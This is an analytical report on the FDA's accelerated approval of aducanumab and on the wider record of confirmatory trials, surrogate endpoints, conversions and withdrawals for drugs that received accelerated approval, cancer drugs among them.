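Biogen's main explanation was that too few ENGAGE patients had received enough of the drug. During the trials, the company changed the rules to let APOE4 carriers build up to 10 mg and to let patients resume treatment after brain swelling. ENGAGE had enrolled more of its patients before these changes. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29 per cent of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22 per cent in ENGAGE. Biogen also pointed to a few patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group who declined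 extremely fast, and to a subgroup who received at least 14 high doses and did about as well as patients in EMERGE.

These explanations are possible but not very convincing. If the benefit were proportional to the share of patients on full dosing, ENGAGE should still have shown about three quarters of the benefit in EMERGE. The low-dose group in ENGAGE also did better than the high-dose group, the opposite of what we would expect if patients had received too little of the drug. And Biogen looked for these explanations after seeing the results, when it is usually possible to find some subgroup that did well.

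Chance could also explain why the two trials' results differ by 0.42 points. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in twenty even if the drug worked equally well in both trials. The average of the two results, weighted by their precision, is a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03, so aducanumab might have had a small benefit or none.

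### How the FDA reached its decision

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, is the fullest account of the decision to approve aducanumab, which was sold as Aduhelm. In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data with Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and at that meeting, on 14 June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the results together in a working group.

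The FDA's statisticians had doubts from the start. In September 2019 their reviewer concluded that the trials did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. The statisticians raised their concerns, and from about October they were no longer invited to the working group.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and on 6 November the FDA consulted its outside advisory committee on drugs for the nervous system. None of the 11 members recommended approval, and they did not think it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. The committee did not discuss whether plaque removal could justify approval, because Dunn told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

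For nine months, officials considered aducanumab for regular approval. They changed course in April 2021:

- On 7 April, an internal council of senior FDA experts gave unfavourable feedback on the drug. Officials then began serious discussion of accelerated approval, which they had listed as an option in 2019.
- On 26 April, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug centre, held a briefing on the new plan. She supported it, as did the heads of the agency's biologics and cancer centres. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval.
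- On 28 April, officials told Biogen that they were considering accelerated approval.
- On 7 June, the FDA approved the drug because it reduced amyloid plaque.

Neither the outside advisers nor the internal council had considered amyloid as a surrogate. In guidance to companies issued in 2018 and still in force, the FDA had advised that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such a biomarker would be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit.

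Within weeks of the approval, three members of the advisory committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The FDA gave Biogen more than eight years, until August 2029, to complete a confirmatory trial. EMERGE and ENGAGE had run for less than half that time. The agency also approved the drug for Alzheimer's disease in general, although Biogen had tested it only in people at an early stage. A month later, after doctors objected, the FDA revised the label to recommend starting treatment at the stages Biogen had studied.

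### The congressional investigation

Staff of the two House committees, both then controlled by Democrats, spent 18 months investigating and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020. The true total is unknown because the agency did not keep a complete record.

They particularly criticized the briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA and the drug's maker normally write separate documents, but the FDA and Biogen wrote this one together. The agency had done that only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff drafted at least one paragraph and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's own section. The statisticians saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due.

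Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. The House committees found that the company had estimated peak sales of $18 billion a year and had calculated that the drug could cost Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, $12 billion in one year. Some patients would have faced bills of up to a fifth of their income. Biogen's staff had worried that a broad label would go beyond the evidence, but the company decided not to contest it with the FDA.

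The FDA had already reviewed its own conduct in a report finished eight days before the approval. It concluded that working closely with Biogen before the application was appropriate because patients had so few options, although the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". It also said that officials should not have used a joint briefing document when they disagreed among themselves. The congressional investigators replied that the agency had agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analyses needed to tell whether the drug looked promising.

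Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported the public responses in 2021. Dunn and Cavazzoni defended the decision in newspaper and journal articles, arguing that accelerated approval had sped up progress against cancer and that later trials had often confirmed a benefit. Janet Woodcock, by then acting head of the FDA, acknowledged that the agency had handled the process poorly and asked for an independent investigation of its contacts with Biogen. Sandrock wrote that the company welcomed a formal review, and Biogen's chief executive called the price "fair".

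Some of the FDA officials who recommended approval had spent a year helping to assemble the case for it, while the working group had continued without the statisticians who doubted it. The FDA is supposed to advise companies, and close contact with a company doesn't show that its drug is ineffective. But an outside committee is a useful check when officials have been this involved, and the agency did not ask its committee about the argument it eventually relied on.

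### Medicare and the end of aducanumab

Insurers decide whether to pay for a drug that the FDA has approved for sale. Several large hospitals, private insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to provide or cover aducanumab. Biogen earned only $3 million from it in 2021, and cut the price to $28,200 starting in January 2022.

In April 2022 Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected more than 85 per cent of its patients to be on Medicare, so the decision ended any prospect of large sales. Later that month the company withdrew its European application, and in May it announced that it was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug.

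Biogen stopped work on aducanumab in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, ENVISION, before it had produced results. Patients had been able to buy the drug for more than two years, and nobody had established whether it helped them. Medicare limited the use of this unproven drug much more effectively than the FDA did, but it could do so only because most people with Alzheimer's are old enough to qualify for the programme.

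### Can a surrogate justify approval when clinical results conflict?

The FDA argued that removing plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and aducanumab clearly removed plaque in both trials. The clinical results were mixed, so the drug might still have worked. FDA officials told the House committees that they had also relied on data from two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab. Some of those data appeared only after the advisory committee had met. Investigators in all three development programmes had reported both a reduction in plaque and a clinical benefit.

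Seven members of the advisory committee, led by Caleb Alexander of Johns Hopkins University, explained their objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2021. According to Alzforum, they argued that an effective surrogate should correlate strongly with a clinical endpoint, and that the FDA's own statistical review had found no correlation between changes in amyloid and changes in thinking or functioning. They added that the agency had given no solid scientific rationale for using the surrogate and had never asked them about it.

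A more basic problem is that a surrogate stands in for an outcome nobody has measured yet, and Biogen had already measured the outcome in two trials with more than 3,000 patients. Those results were evidence about the surrogate as well as the drug, since the high dose in ENGAGE removed a lot of plaque without helping patients. Anyone who uses plaque removal to settle the conflict between the trials in the drug's favour has to explain why removing plaque did not help patients in ENGAGE.

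Some of the supporting analyses left out the result that caused this difficulty. The Biogen-led review describes one that compared aducanumab treatment groups and found that those with more plaque removal also had more benefit on CDR-SB. It included EMERGE, the low-dose group in ENGAGE and an early trial, but not ENGAGE's high-dose group. The review also cites a similar analysis across drugs, which reports a correlation of 0.78 when that group is included and 0.84 when it is left out.

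In principle, evidence from other drugs could support the FDA's decision. If several antibodies clear plaque and slow decline, a mixed result for another one is more likely to conceal a real benefit, and a well-validated surrogate could reasonably tip the balance toward approval. But in the spring of 2021, the evidence from the other two antibodies came from mid-stage trials. In the lecanemab trial, for example, the correlation between plaque removal and benefit was 0.80, but it was based on five dose groups and was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

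It also matters that officials turned to the surrogate only after the clinical case had met resistance inside the agency. A company that can win approval on either the outcome or the surrogate has two chances to succeed. The surrogate is the easier of the two, because a drug is unlikely to reach a late-stage trial without affecting the biology it targets. On the evidence available in 2021, the committee members had the better argument.

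### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, and donanemab, from Eli Lilly, have since succeeded in large trials that measured patients' thinking and functioning.

The lecanemab trial, Clarity AD, had 1,795 participants. After 18 months, CDR-SB scores had worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. The difference of 0.45 points, or 27 per cent less decline, was statistically significant (p < 0.001). These results were already available when the FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, based on plaque removal in an earlier trial. The FDA converted this to regular approval that July, based on the benefit shown in Clarity AD.

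The donanemab trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, lasted 76 weeks. Among patients with low or medium levels of tau, those on donanemab worsened by 0.67 points less on CDR-SB than those on placebo. They also did better on the trial's main endpoint, a scale that combines thinking and daily activities. Donanemab received regular approval in July 2024.

Both drugs can cause brain swelling, which scans showed in 12.6 per cent of treated patients in the lecanemab trial and 24 per cent in the donanemab trial. Most cases cause no symptoms, but some patients have headaches, confusion or seizures, and a few have died. Among patients taking blood thinners, 2.5 per cent of those on lecanemab and none of those on placebo had a brain haemorrhage. European regulators initially refused both drugs, then approved them only for people with at most one copy of the APOE4 variant, because two copies greatly increase the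 risk of swelling and bleeding.

### Does removing more plaque help patients more?

Ackley, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed 14 trials in *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials* (2021) and concluded that lowering amyloid did not substantially improve cognition. They could not include the large lecanemab and donanemab trials, which had not finished. When Ackley's group added those trials and two of another antibody, gantenerumab, in *Estimated effects of amyloid reduction on cognitive change* (2023), they found a small benefit. Santos and da Silva report it as about 0.06 points less decline on CDR-SB for each 10 centiloids of plaque removed.

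The table applies that estimate to the main trials. A negative number means that treated patients declined less than those on placebo.

| Trial and drug | Plaque removed (centiloids) | Predicted effect on CDR-SB | Observed effect (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, high-dose aducanumab | 64 | −0.39 | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) |
| ENGAGE, high-dose aducanumab | 54 | −0.32 | +0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
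| Clarity AD, lecanemab | 59 | −0.35 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, donanemab | 88 | −0.53 | −0.67 (−0.95 to −0.40) |

The prediction fits three of the four trials, though the lecanemab and donanemab trials fit partly because the estimate used their data. ENGAGE still doesn't fit, because its confidence interval just excludes the predicted benefit.

In its two large trials, gantenerumab removed 66 and 56 centiloids of plaque relative to placebo after 116 weeks, about as much as aducanumab had removed in 78 weeks. Neither trial found a significant clinical benefit on its own, although the effect on CDR-SB became significant when researchers pooled them. One theory is that patients benefit only once their plaque falls below a certain level. About 80 per cent of patients on donanemab reached the usual cut-off for a negative scan, compared with just over a quarter of those on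 gantenerumab. The Biogen-led review advises against relying on this theory because the analyses behind it sort trials by statistical significance, which depends partly on the number of patients.

Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough recent test of trial-level surrogacy, meaning whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across trials. In *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, they analysed 23 trials of seven antibodies. Across all the drugs, larger reductions in plaque went with larger benefits on CDR-SB, and a drug that removed no plaque would be expected to have almost no effect. They describe this relationship as strong.

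It is less useful for judging a new drug than that suggests. By the central estimates, a drug that lowered the SUVR by 0.3 should reduce decline by about 0.45 points, much as lecanemab did. The trials scatter around the line with a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Even if we knew the line exactly, such a drug could reduce decline by anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7 points.

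The relationship was also much weaker on another common test of cognition, and the analysis found no clear relationship on a third. Ren and colleagues could not establish it for any single antibody using only that antibody's trials. When they also used data from the other drugs, they found a moderate relationship for aducanumab and lecanemab. This helps only if the antibodies work in similar enough ways, and the researchers caution that the relationship may not hold for new treatments.

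Better data exist, but most researchers can't get them. Companies have restricted access to individual patients' results from the trials of effective antibodies, so Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025), in *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal*, had to use a trial of solanezumab, which barely affects plaque. They estimated that changes in amyloid explained 23 per cent of the drug's effect on cognition, but the confidence interval ran from −125 to 253 per cent, so the result is uninformative.

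### The Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a much more negative assessment, summarised in *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*. The reviewers pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants and judged that the drugs had a trivial effect on cognition and dementia severity after 18 months. For every 1,000 people treated, 119 had brain swelling, compared with 12 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring clinically meaningful benefits, and that researchers should look for other treatments.

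Critics objected that the reviewers had averaged very different drugs. Bernath, Brosch and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Cochrane review*, argue that including older antibodies that failed to clear plaque diluted the benefits of lecanemab and donanemab. Santos and da Silva consider the review careful but agree with part of this criticism. Four of the seven antibodies removed plaque incompletely or not at all, so the average can't show what happens when a drug removes it successfully.

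This seems to refute Cochrane's conclusion about amyloid removal. It doesn't show that the benefits are large, because the results for lecanemab and donanemab are also small. The later trials have made it more plausible that removing plaque slows the disease somewhat, so the FDA's view of amyloid looks better now than it did in 2021. But they don't show that aducanumab worked, and they could not have justified the FDA's decision because the agency made it before they finished.

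### Would patients notice the difference?

A confidence interval that excludes zero is evidence that a drug has an effect, but the effect may still be too small to matter. Santos and da Silva cite estimates that the smallest important difference on CDR-SB is about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for those with mild dementia. The average benefits of lecanemab (0.45) and donanemab (0.67) are smaller than both.

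These thresholds are imperfect because researchers derived them for drugs that relieve symptoms. A drug that slows the disease might be worth having even if nobody notices a difference in the first 18 months. An average can also hide variation between patients. Clinicians score each area in steps of at least half a point, so no individual patient gains exactly 0.45.

The benefit of lecanemab can also be expressed as a delay in decline. If patients on placebo declined steadily during the trial, they reached the treated group's final score after about 13 months instead of 18, so the drug delayed decline by about five months. Bernath and colleagues think such a delay is meaningful for patients and their families, and note that regulators often approve cancer drugs that extend life by two to four months. But patients have to weigh this benefit against regular infusions, repeated brain scans and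 the risk of swelling or bleeding.

The trials may also have mismeasured the benefit. Brain swelling and reactions to the infusion can reveal who is receiving the drug. CDR-SB depends on the judgement of clinicians and relatives, who may be more optimistic about a patient they believe is on treatment. Santos and da Silva point out that nobody knows the size or even the direction of this bias.

It is still uncertain whether the benefit grows with time. When the main trials ended, patients on placebo could switch to the drug, and after three years those who had started early were still doing better than those who had started late. The gap between treated patients and similar untreated people from other studies also widened. But those comparisons were not randomised, many patients had not reached three years, and decline within the treated groups did not slow. Two other trials, AHEAD 3-45 and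 TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, are testing lecanemab and donanemab in people with amyloid in their brains but no symptoms yet. As of September 2026, neither had reported results.

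## How often are confirmatory trials finished, and what do they show?

Biogen ended aducanumab's confirmatory trial before it produced results, but for most of the older accelerated approvals, companies finished a trial and the FDA converted the approval to a regular one. However, the FDA can convert an approval without evidence that patients live longer or feel better, and it has done so for some drugs.

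A drug may have no proven benefit for three reasons. A trial may have given good evidence that the drug doesn't help. A trial may have failed to show a benefit that could still exist, perhaps because few patients died or because control patients later took the drug. Or nobody may have measured survival or quality of life. In all three cases, news reports often say that the drug doesn't work.

### How many trials are finished?

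The aducanumab approval prompted an inquiry by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Its 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date, by about 20 months on average according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

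The table compares this count with two later ones. The 2024 figures come from *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by the American advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. The 2025 figures come from *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), a conference poster by the consultancy Precision AQ. The poster has a smaller total because it leaves out vaccines and gene and cell therapies.

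| Approvals granted by the end of | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 278 | 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 2024 | 344 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| 2025 | 291 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the median time from accelerated approval to conversion was 3.2 years for approvals up to 2021. Many of the approvals were recent, so a conversion rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that the other half failed. Beakes-Read and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance*, grouped the same 278 approvals by decade. The FDA had converted 44 of the 52 from the first decade, 44 of the 59 from the second, and 51 of the 167 from the third. The first decade may be a poor guide to how the recent approvals will turn out, because 65 per cent of its approvals were for infectious diseases, mainly HIV.

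The most recent official record covers only cancer. In July 2026, the FDA's *Ongoing Cancer Accelerated Approvals* listed 56 indications awaiting confirmation, and 18 of them were past the date by which the company originally agreed to report. The oldest was for pralatrexate, a lymphoma drug that received accelerated approval in 2009. Trials for some of the 18 may be finished, because an indication stays on the list until the FDA updates the drug's label.

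In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements across all diseases in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was about 4.6 months, and seven were more than a year late. Most pending trials are not late, and most late ones are only months late, but a few drugs have stayed on sale for many years without confirmation.

### What happened to 46 cancer approvals

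Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, studied what the trials found and published their results in *JAMA* in April 2024. Kesselheim was one of the FDA advisers who had resigned over aducanumab. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) summarised the study in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

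Between 2013 and mid-2023, the FDA granted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, counting each indication separately. A study followed 46 of these, all granted by the end of 2017, for a median of 6.3 years. Hayes (2024) gives the breakdown in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*.

| Result by mid-2023 | Indications |
|---|---|
| Converted, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
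| Converted, with longer survival only | 7 |
| Converted, with better quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted, with neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Confirmatory trial still running | 7 |

The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 accelerated approvals (63 per cent) to regular approval, but the drug had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial in only 20 cases (43 per cent). If all seven unfinished trials succeed, that share will rise to 59 per cent.

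According to the study's key points, reproduced in Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), 41 per cent of indications "did not improve overall survival or quality of life". These are the ten withdrawn indications and the nine that the FDA converted with neither benefit shown. Some of these drugs may still be useful, because most of the nine had succeeded on some other measure and companies withdraw drugs for several reasons. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined 31 cancer withdrawals between 1992 and 2024. The reason was a lack of benefit in 12 cases, worries about safety or effectiveness in ten, and missing confirmatory data in nine, where nobody had found out whether the drug worked.

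The 43 per cent could also be too high as a measure of worthwhile benefit, because Liu and his colleagues counted any statistically significant improvement, including some that may have been too small to matter to patients.

### What the conversions rested on

Liu and his colleagues also examined every conversion among the 129 pairs, including those with less than five years of follow-up. There were 48. Working back from the percentages in AACR's summary, the evidence was:

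- overall survival in 19 cases;
- progression-free survival in 21;
- response rate together with how long the responses lasted in five;
- response rate alone in two;
- a negative confirmatory trial in one, which the FDA converted anyway.

Of the 48 conversions, 29 (60 per cent) were not based on overall survival. According to Hayes, none of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rate, compared with seven of 19 between 2021 and 2023.

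A confirmatory trial may also test the drug in different patients. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that the indication changed in 62 per cent of conversions. In 38 per cent of conversions, the drug moved to an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer, and in another 17 per cent the indication became broader in some other way. These changes help more patients if the drug works, but they can leave it unclear whether the drug benefits the patients for whom it was first approved.

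The maker of the lymphoma drug romidepsin withdrew its indication for peripheral T-cell lymphoma after a confirmatory trial found no benefit. Tibau and colleagues explain that the drug seems to help only in one subtype of the disease, which the trial did not specifically target. The trial is therefore good evidence against giving romidepsin to everyone in the group studied, but much weaker evidence against giving it to patients with that subtype.

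### Using one surrogate to confirm another

Suppose the FDA approves a drug because it shrinks tumours, and the company then runs a confirmatory trial showing that it shrinks tumours in more patients. The second result makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, and it can show whether the shrinkage lasts. But it doesn't show whether shrinkage helps patients, which was the main uncertainty.

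In June 2020, for example, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Merck's immunotherapy pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for patients whose solid tumours had at least ten mutations per million DNA bases and who had no satisfactory treatments left. ONS Voice reports that the evidence came from KEYNOTE-158, a non-randomised trial. According to The Cancer Letter's *Keytruda receives second biomarker-based indication from FDA, regardless of tumor type* (2020), the FDA based the approval on response rate and how long responses lasted.

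The FDA then asked for more data on response rate and duration. In October 2026 it granted full approval, again based on KEYNOTE-158 (Ryan, 2026, *FDA Grants Full Approval to Pembrolizumab for Unresectable/Metastatic TMB-H Solid Tumors*). Among 220 patients, 36 per cent responded (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 43 per cent), and 58 per cent of the responses lasted at least a year. About a fifth of all patients therefore had a response lasting at least a year, which is impressive in people with no good alternative. The trial had no control group, so it could not show whether the drug helped patients live longer.

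The follow-up still had some effect on the approval. The FDA had required separate results for tumours with between 10 and 13 mutations per million bases, and the new approval covers only tumours with at least 13. More data on a surrogate can therefore show which patients respond, but not how much the response benefits them.

Other approvals have the same problem. For 18 of the 56 indications on the FDA's July 2026 list, the only evidence required is more data on response and its duration. Only three requirements explicitly make overall survival the main endpoint, although many include it as a secondary endpoint. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main endpoint.

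Confirming a response rate with progression-free survival is better than measuring the response rate again. Such a trial usually has a control group, and delaying tumour growth can spare patients symptoms or a harsher treatment. How much progression-free survival adds depends on the cancer. In the 14 lung cancer trials described earlier, neither measure predicted overall survival, so a company that used one to confirm the other would have learned very little about how long patients live.

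Results outside cancer are similar. Craven (2025), in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints*, describes a second study by Liu and colleagues, which covered 50 products for 26 diseases that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. The products included 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, three were no longer marketed for that use, and 28 still had accelerated approval. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates and nine on clinical outcomes. In seven cases, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the trial behind the original approval.

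Half of the 28 unconverted products had held their approval for less than about 3.7 years, and companies typically had 4.6 years to report, so the lack of conversion is not evidence of failure. The seven repeated endpoints are more worrying, because the benefit of those products may remain unmeasured. Liu told Craven that once the FDA has converted an approval, the company has little reason to study clinical outcomes, since the trial might be negative.

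### The case of imatinib

Defenders of accelerated approval think Liu and his colleagues ask for the wrong kind of proof. *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, a signed commentary in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, uses imatinib to argue this.

Chronic myeloid leukaemia used to kill most of the people who developed it. Imatinib, which blocks the abnormal protein that drives the disease, made it a condition people can live with for decades. The FDA gave imatinib accelerated approval in 2001 based on surrogate endpoints, and full approval two years later based on progression-free survival. Nobody has run a randomised trial designed to show that imatinib extends survival, and the commentary argues that nobody ever will, because patients would not agree to go without a drug that so clearly works.

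The same problem affects newer CML drugs. Patients on existing treatment live so long that a survival trial would take impractically long, so the FDA relies on tests of how much leukaemia remains, such as whether doctors can still find the abnormal chromosome. Two of the conversions that Liu and his colleagues gave as examples of approvals lacking survival and quality-of-life data were for CML drugs.

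The commentary also explains why a trial may miss a real survival benefit. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, used to say that "a failed trial does not mean a failed drug". Patients may agree to join a control group only if they can switch to the new drug later, which reduces any difference in survival. They may drop out when another treatment becomes available. The company may also have run the trial in a different indication because nobody would accept randomisation in the original one.

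These are good arguments against headlines that called the drugs useless, and they show that the FDA is sometimes right to convert an accelerated approval to a regular one without a survival trial. How many of the conversions do they justify?

Imatinib was not in the study, because the FDA had approved it long before 2013. It was also an unusually easy case, because doctors knew what happened to people with untreated CML, the drug's effect was very large, and the surrogate measured the cells that cause the disease. Among 102 cancer indications that the FDA later converted to full approval, the median response rate was 38 per cent in the initial trials that reported one (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*). A drug that shrinks tumours in 38 per cent of patients may well extend survival, but, unlike with imatinib, doctors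 can't tell whether it does without a comparison.

The evidence is harder to interpret for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. BioCentury reports that the FDA has approved 17 drugs for it since 2003, mostly through accelerated approval, and that survival for newly diagnosed patients has risen from two years to ten. The drugs have very likely helped as a group, but we can't tell from these figures which of them helped, or whether the newest one adds anything to the others.

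The objection mainly affects nine of the 46 indications, which the FDA converted to regular approval with neither benefit shown. If both CML drugs were among the nine and we counted them as successes, the share of indications with a benefit would rise from 43 to 48 per cent. Counting all nine would raise it to 63 per cent, but would assume that the FDA was right every time.

The objection is also weaker for quality of life. The study counted a drug as beneficial if it improved quality of life, which investigators can measure without waiting ten years for deaths. Cliff recommends measuring it in slow-growing cancers, where later treatments make survival hard to interpret. Yet only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined had reported quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. We don't know whether patients felt better in the other 67, and the difficulty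 of running survival trials doesn't explain why those results are missing.

### Do better drugs get confirmed sooner?

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues examined whether the time a drug takes to reach conversion is related to its value. They studied all 102 cancer indications that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and converted to regular approval by August 2024. The table compares the median time to conversion for drugs with and without various benefits. The benefit scale, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, accounts for survival, side effects and quality of life.

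| Result of the confirmatory trial | Years to conversion if yes | Years to conversion if no |
|---|---|---|
| Longer overall survival | 2.15 | 3.70 |
| Better quality of life (35 trials) | 2.29 | 4.22 |
| High score on the benefit scale (98 trials) | 2.34 | 3.91 |

Drugs whose first trial had a low score on the scale at the time of accelerated approval also took longer, with a median of 3.81 years compared with 2.37 for the rest. Drugs that had a "black box" warning at that time took 4.61 years, compared with 2.90 for those without one.

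One reason is that investigators who expect a large effect can plan a smaller trial, and may be able to stop it early. By the formula given earlier, a trial needs about 87 deaths to detect a halving of the death rate, and about 840 to detect a reduction of one fifth. A company that expects good results also has more reason to hurry.

A long delay may therefore be an early sign that a drug is less likely to show a survival benefit. A third of the 102 indications eventually showed one. Three quarters of those had converted within 3.4 years, while more than half of the others were still waiting. So at most about a fifth of the indications still unconverted at that point went on to show a survival benefit. A doctor choosing between two otherwise similar drugs could reasonably count a long wait against one of them.

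But this evidence has serious weaknesses. The researchers compared one factor at a time, so the type of cancer could explain part of the pattern. Patients with an aggressive cancer die sooner, so a trial can show a survival benefit quickly. In a slow cancer such as CML, even an excellent drug would take longer to confirm and might never show a survival benefit, so a long wait could be due to the disease rather than a weak drug.

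The sample also contains only drugs that succeeded, at least in the FDA's view, so it can't show how often accelerated approvals succeed or how likely a drug still waiting is to be converted. It includes recent approvals only if they converted quickly. The researchers repeated the analysis with 30 withdrawn indications, which they counted as having low benefit, and the differences remained. But they had to leave out 34 indications that were still pending, including some that had been waiting longest. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that conversions had become faster since 2014, which further complicates the analysis.

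### Which approvals end in withdrawal?

Patients would find it more useful to know at the outset which drugs are likely to fail. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues compared the 102 converted indications with 31 withdrawn ones, using only what the FDA knew when it granted accelerated approval. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of withdrawal between two groups, with 1 meaning no difference.

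| Feature at accelerated approval | Odds ratio for withdrawal (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| Low score on the European benefit scale | 4.63 (1.50 to 14.33) |
| Breakthrough Therapy designation | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.75) |
| Drug aimed at a particular genetic change | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.80) |

The FDA gives the Breakthrough Therapy designation to drugs that look much better than existing treatments in early trials, and then advises the company closely. Drugs aimed at a genetic change probably do well because companies can test them in the patients most likely to respond. Immunotherapies given on their own did worse and accounted for eight of the 31 withdrawals, often because they failed to beat standard chemotherapy in a randomised trial.

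A low benefit score only weakly predicts withdrawal. The counts in the two studies by Tibau's group imply that 24 of the 86 indications with low scores were withdrawn (28 per cent), compared with five of the 44 with higher scores (11 per cent). Most indications with low scores still reached regular approval, and the uncertainty intervals are wide because there were few withdrawals. The FDA often converts accelerated approvals to regular ones based on surrogate endpoints, so a model that predicts conversion doesn't necessarily predict whether a drug helps patients.

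The experts and companies that Kaltenboeck and colleagues consulted both thought that a drug was more likely to succeed if it had a large effect on the surrogate, and less likely if the effect was small or the confirmatory trial was poorly designed. They were also wary of using accelerated approval as a "salvage option" for a drug whose evidence is too weak for full approval, which fairly describes how the FDA came to approve aducanumab.

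## Why do confirmatory trials run late, and why do unproven drugs stay on sale?

A company with accelerated approval can already sell its drug, so a confirmatory trial puts its sales at risk. Patients who can get the drug from a doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. When a trial fails, the FDA can take years to remove the drug, partly because patients often want to keep it.

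### What a company gains from finishing

Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year, its confirmatory trial has a 50% chance of failing, and failure would end sales immediately. Delaying the result by a year then adds $100 million in expected sales.

A convincing trial result may also increase a drug's sales, because insurers limit access to expensive drugs with uncertain benefits, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues report. A company that believes in its drug therefore has a reason to finish the trial quickly, and companies are most tempted to delay trials of the drugs most likely to fail.

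It's hard to prove that a company has stalled on purpose, because trials also run late for innocent reasons. But a lot of money can be at stake. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported 2025 sales of $965.6 million for eteplirsen and two similar drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. None of the three has succeeded in a confirmatory trial.

Other companies can't afford the trial until they have something to sell. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe Stealth BioTherapeutics, which developed elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart and slows growth in boys. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have it. In 2021 the FDA declined to review the company's first application. It rejected the next one, and Stealth laid off 30 per cent of its staff. In September 2025 the agency granted accelerated approval using a surrogate it had suggested itself, the strength of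 patients' knee muscles. Stealth had planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a priority review voucher, a transferable right to a faster FDA review, which it expected to receive on approval.

Janet Woodcock made a similar argument for eteplirsen in 2016, when she warned that Sarepta might run out of money. The approval largely solved that problem. According to RAPS, Sarepta's shares rose by more than 80 per cent and the company received a voucher it could sell. By 2025 it was selling almost $1.9 billion of drugs a year, yet eteplirsen still had only accelerated approval. A company may need an early approval because it is short of money, but that doesn't explain why it still hasn't confirmed the benefit after years of large sales.

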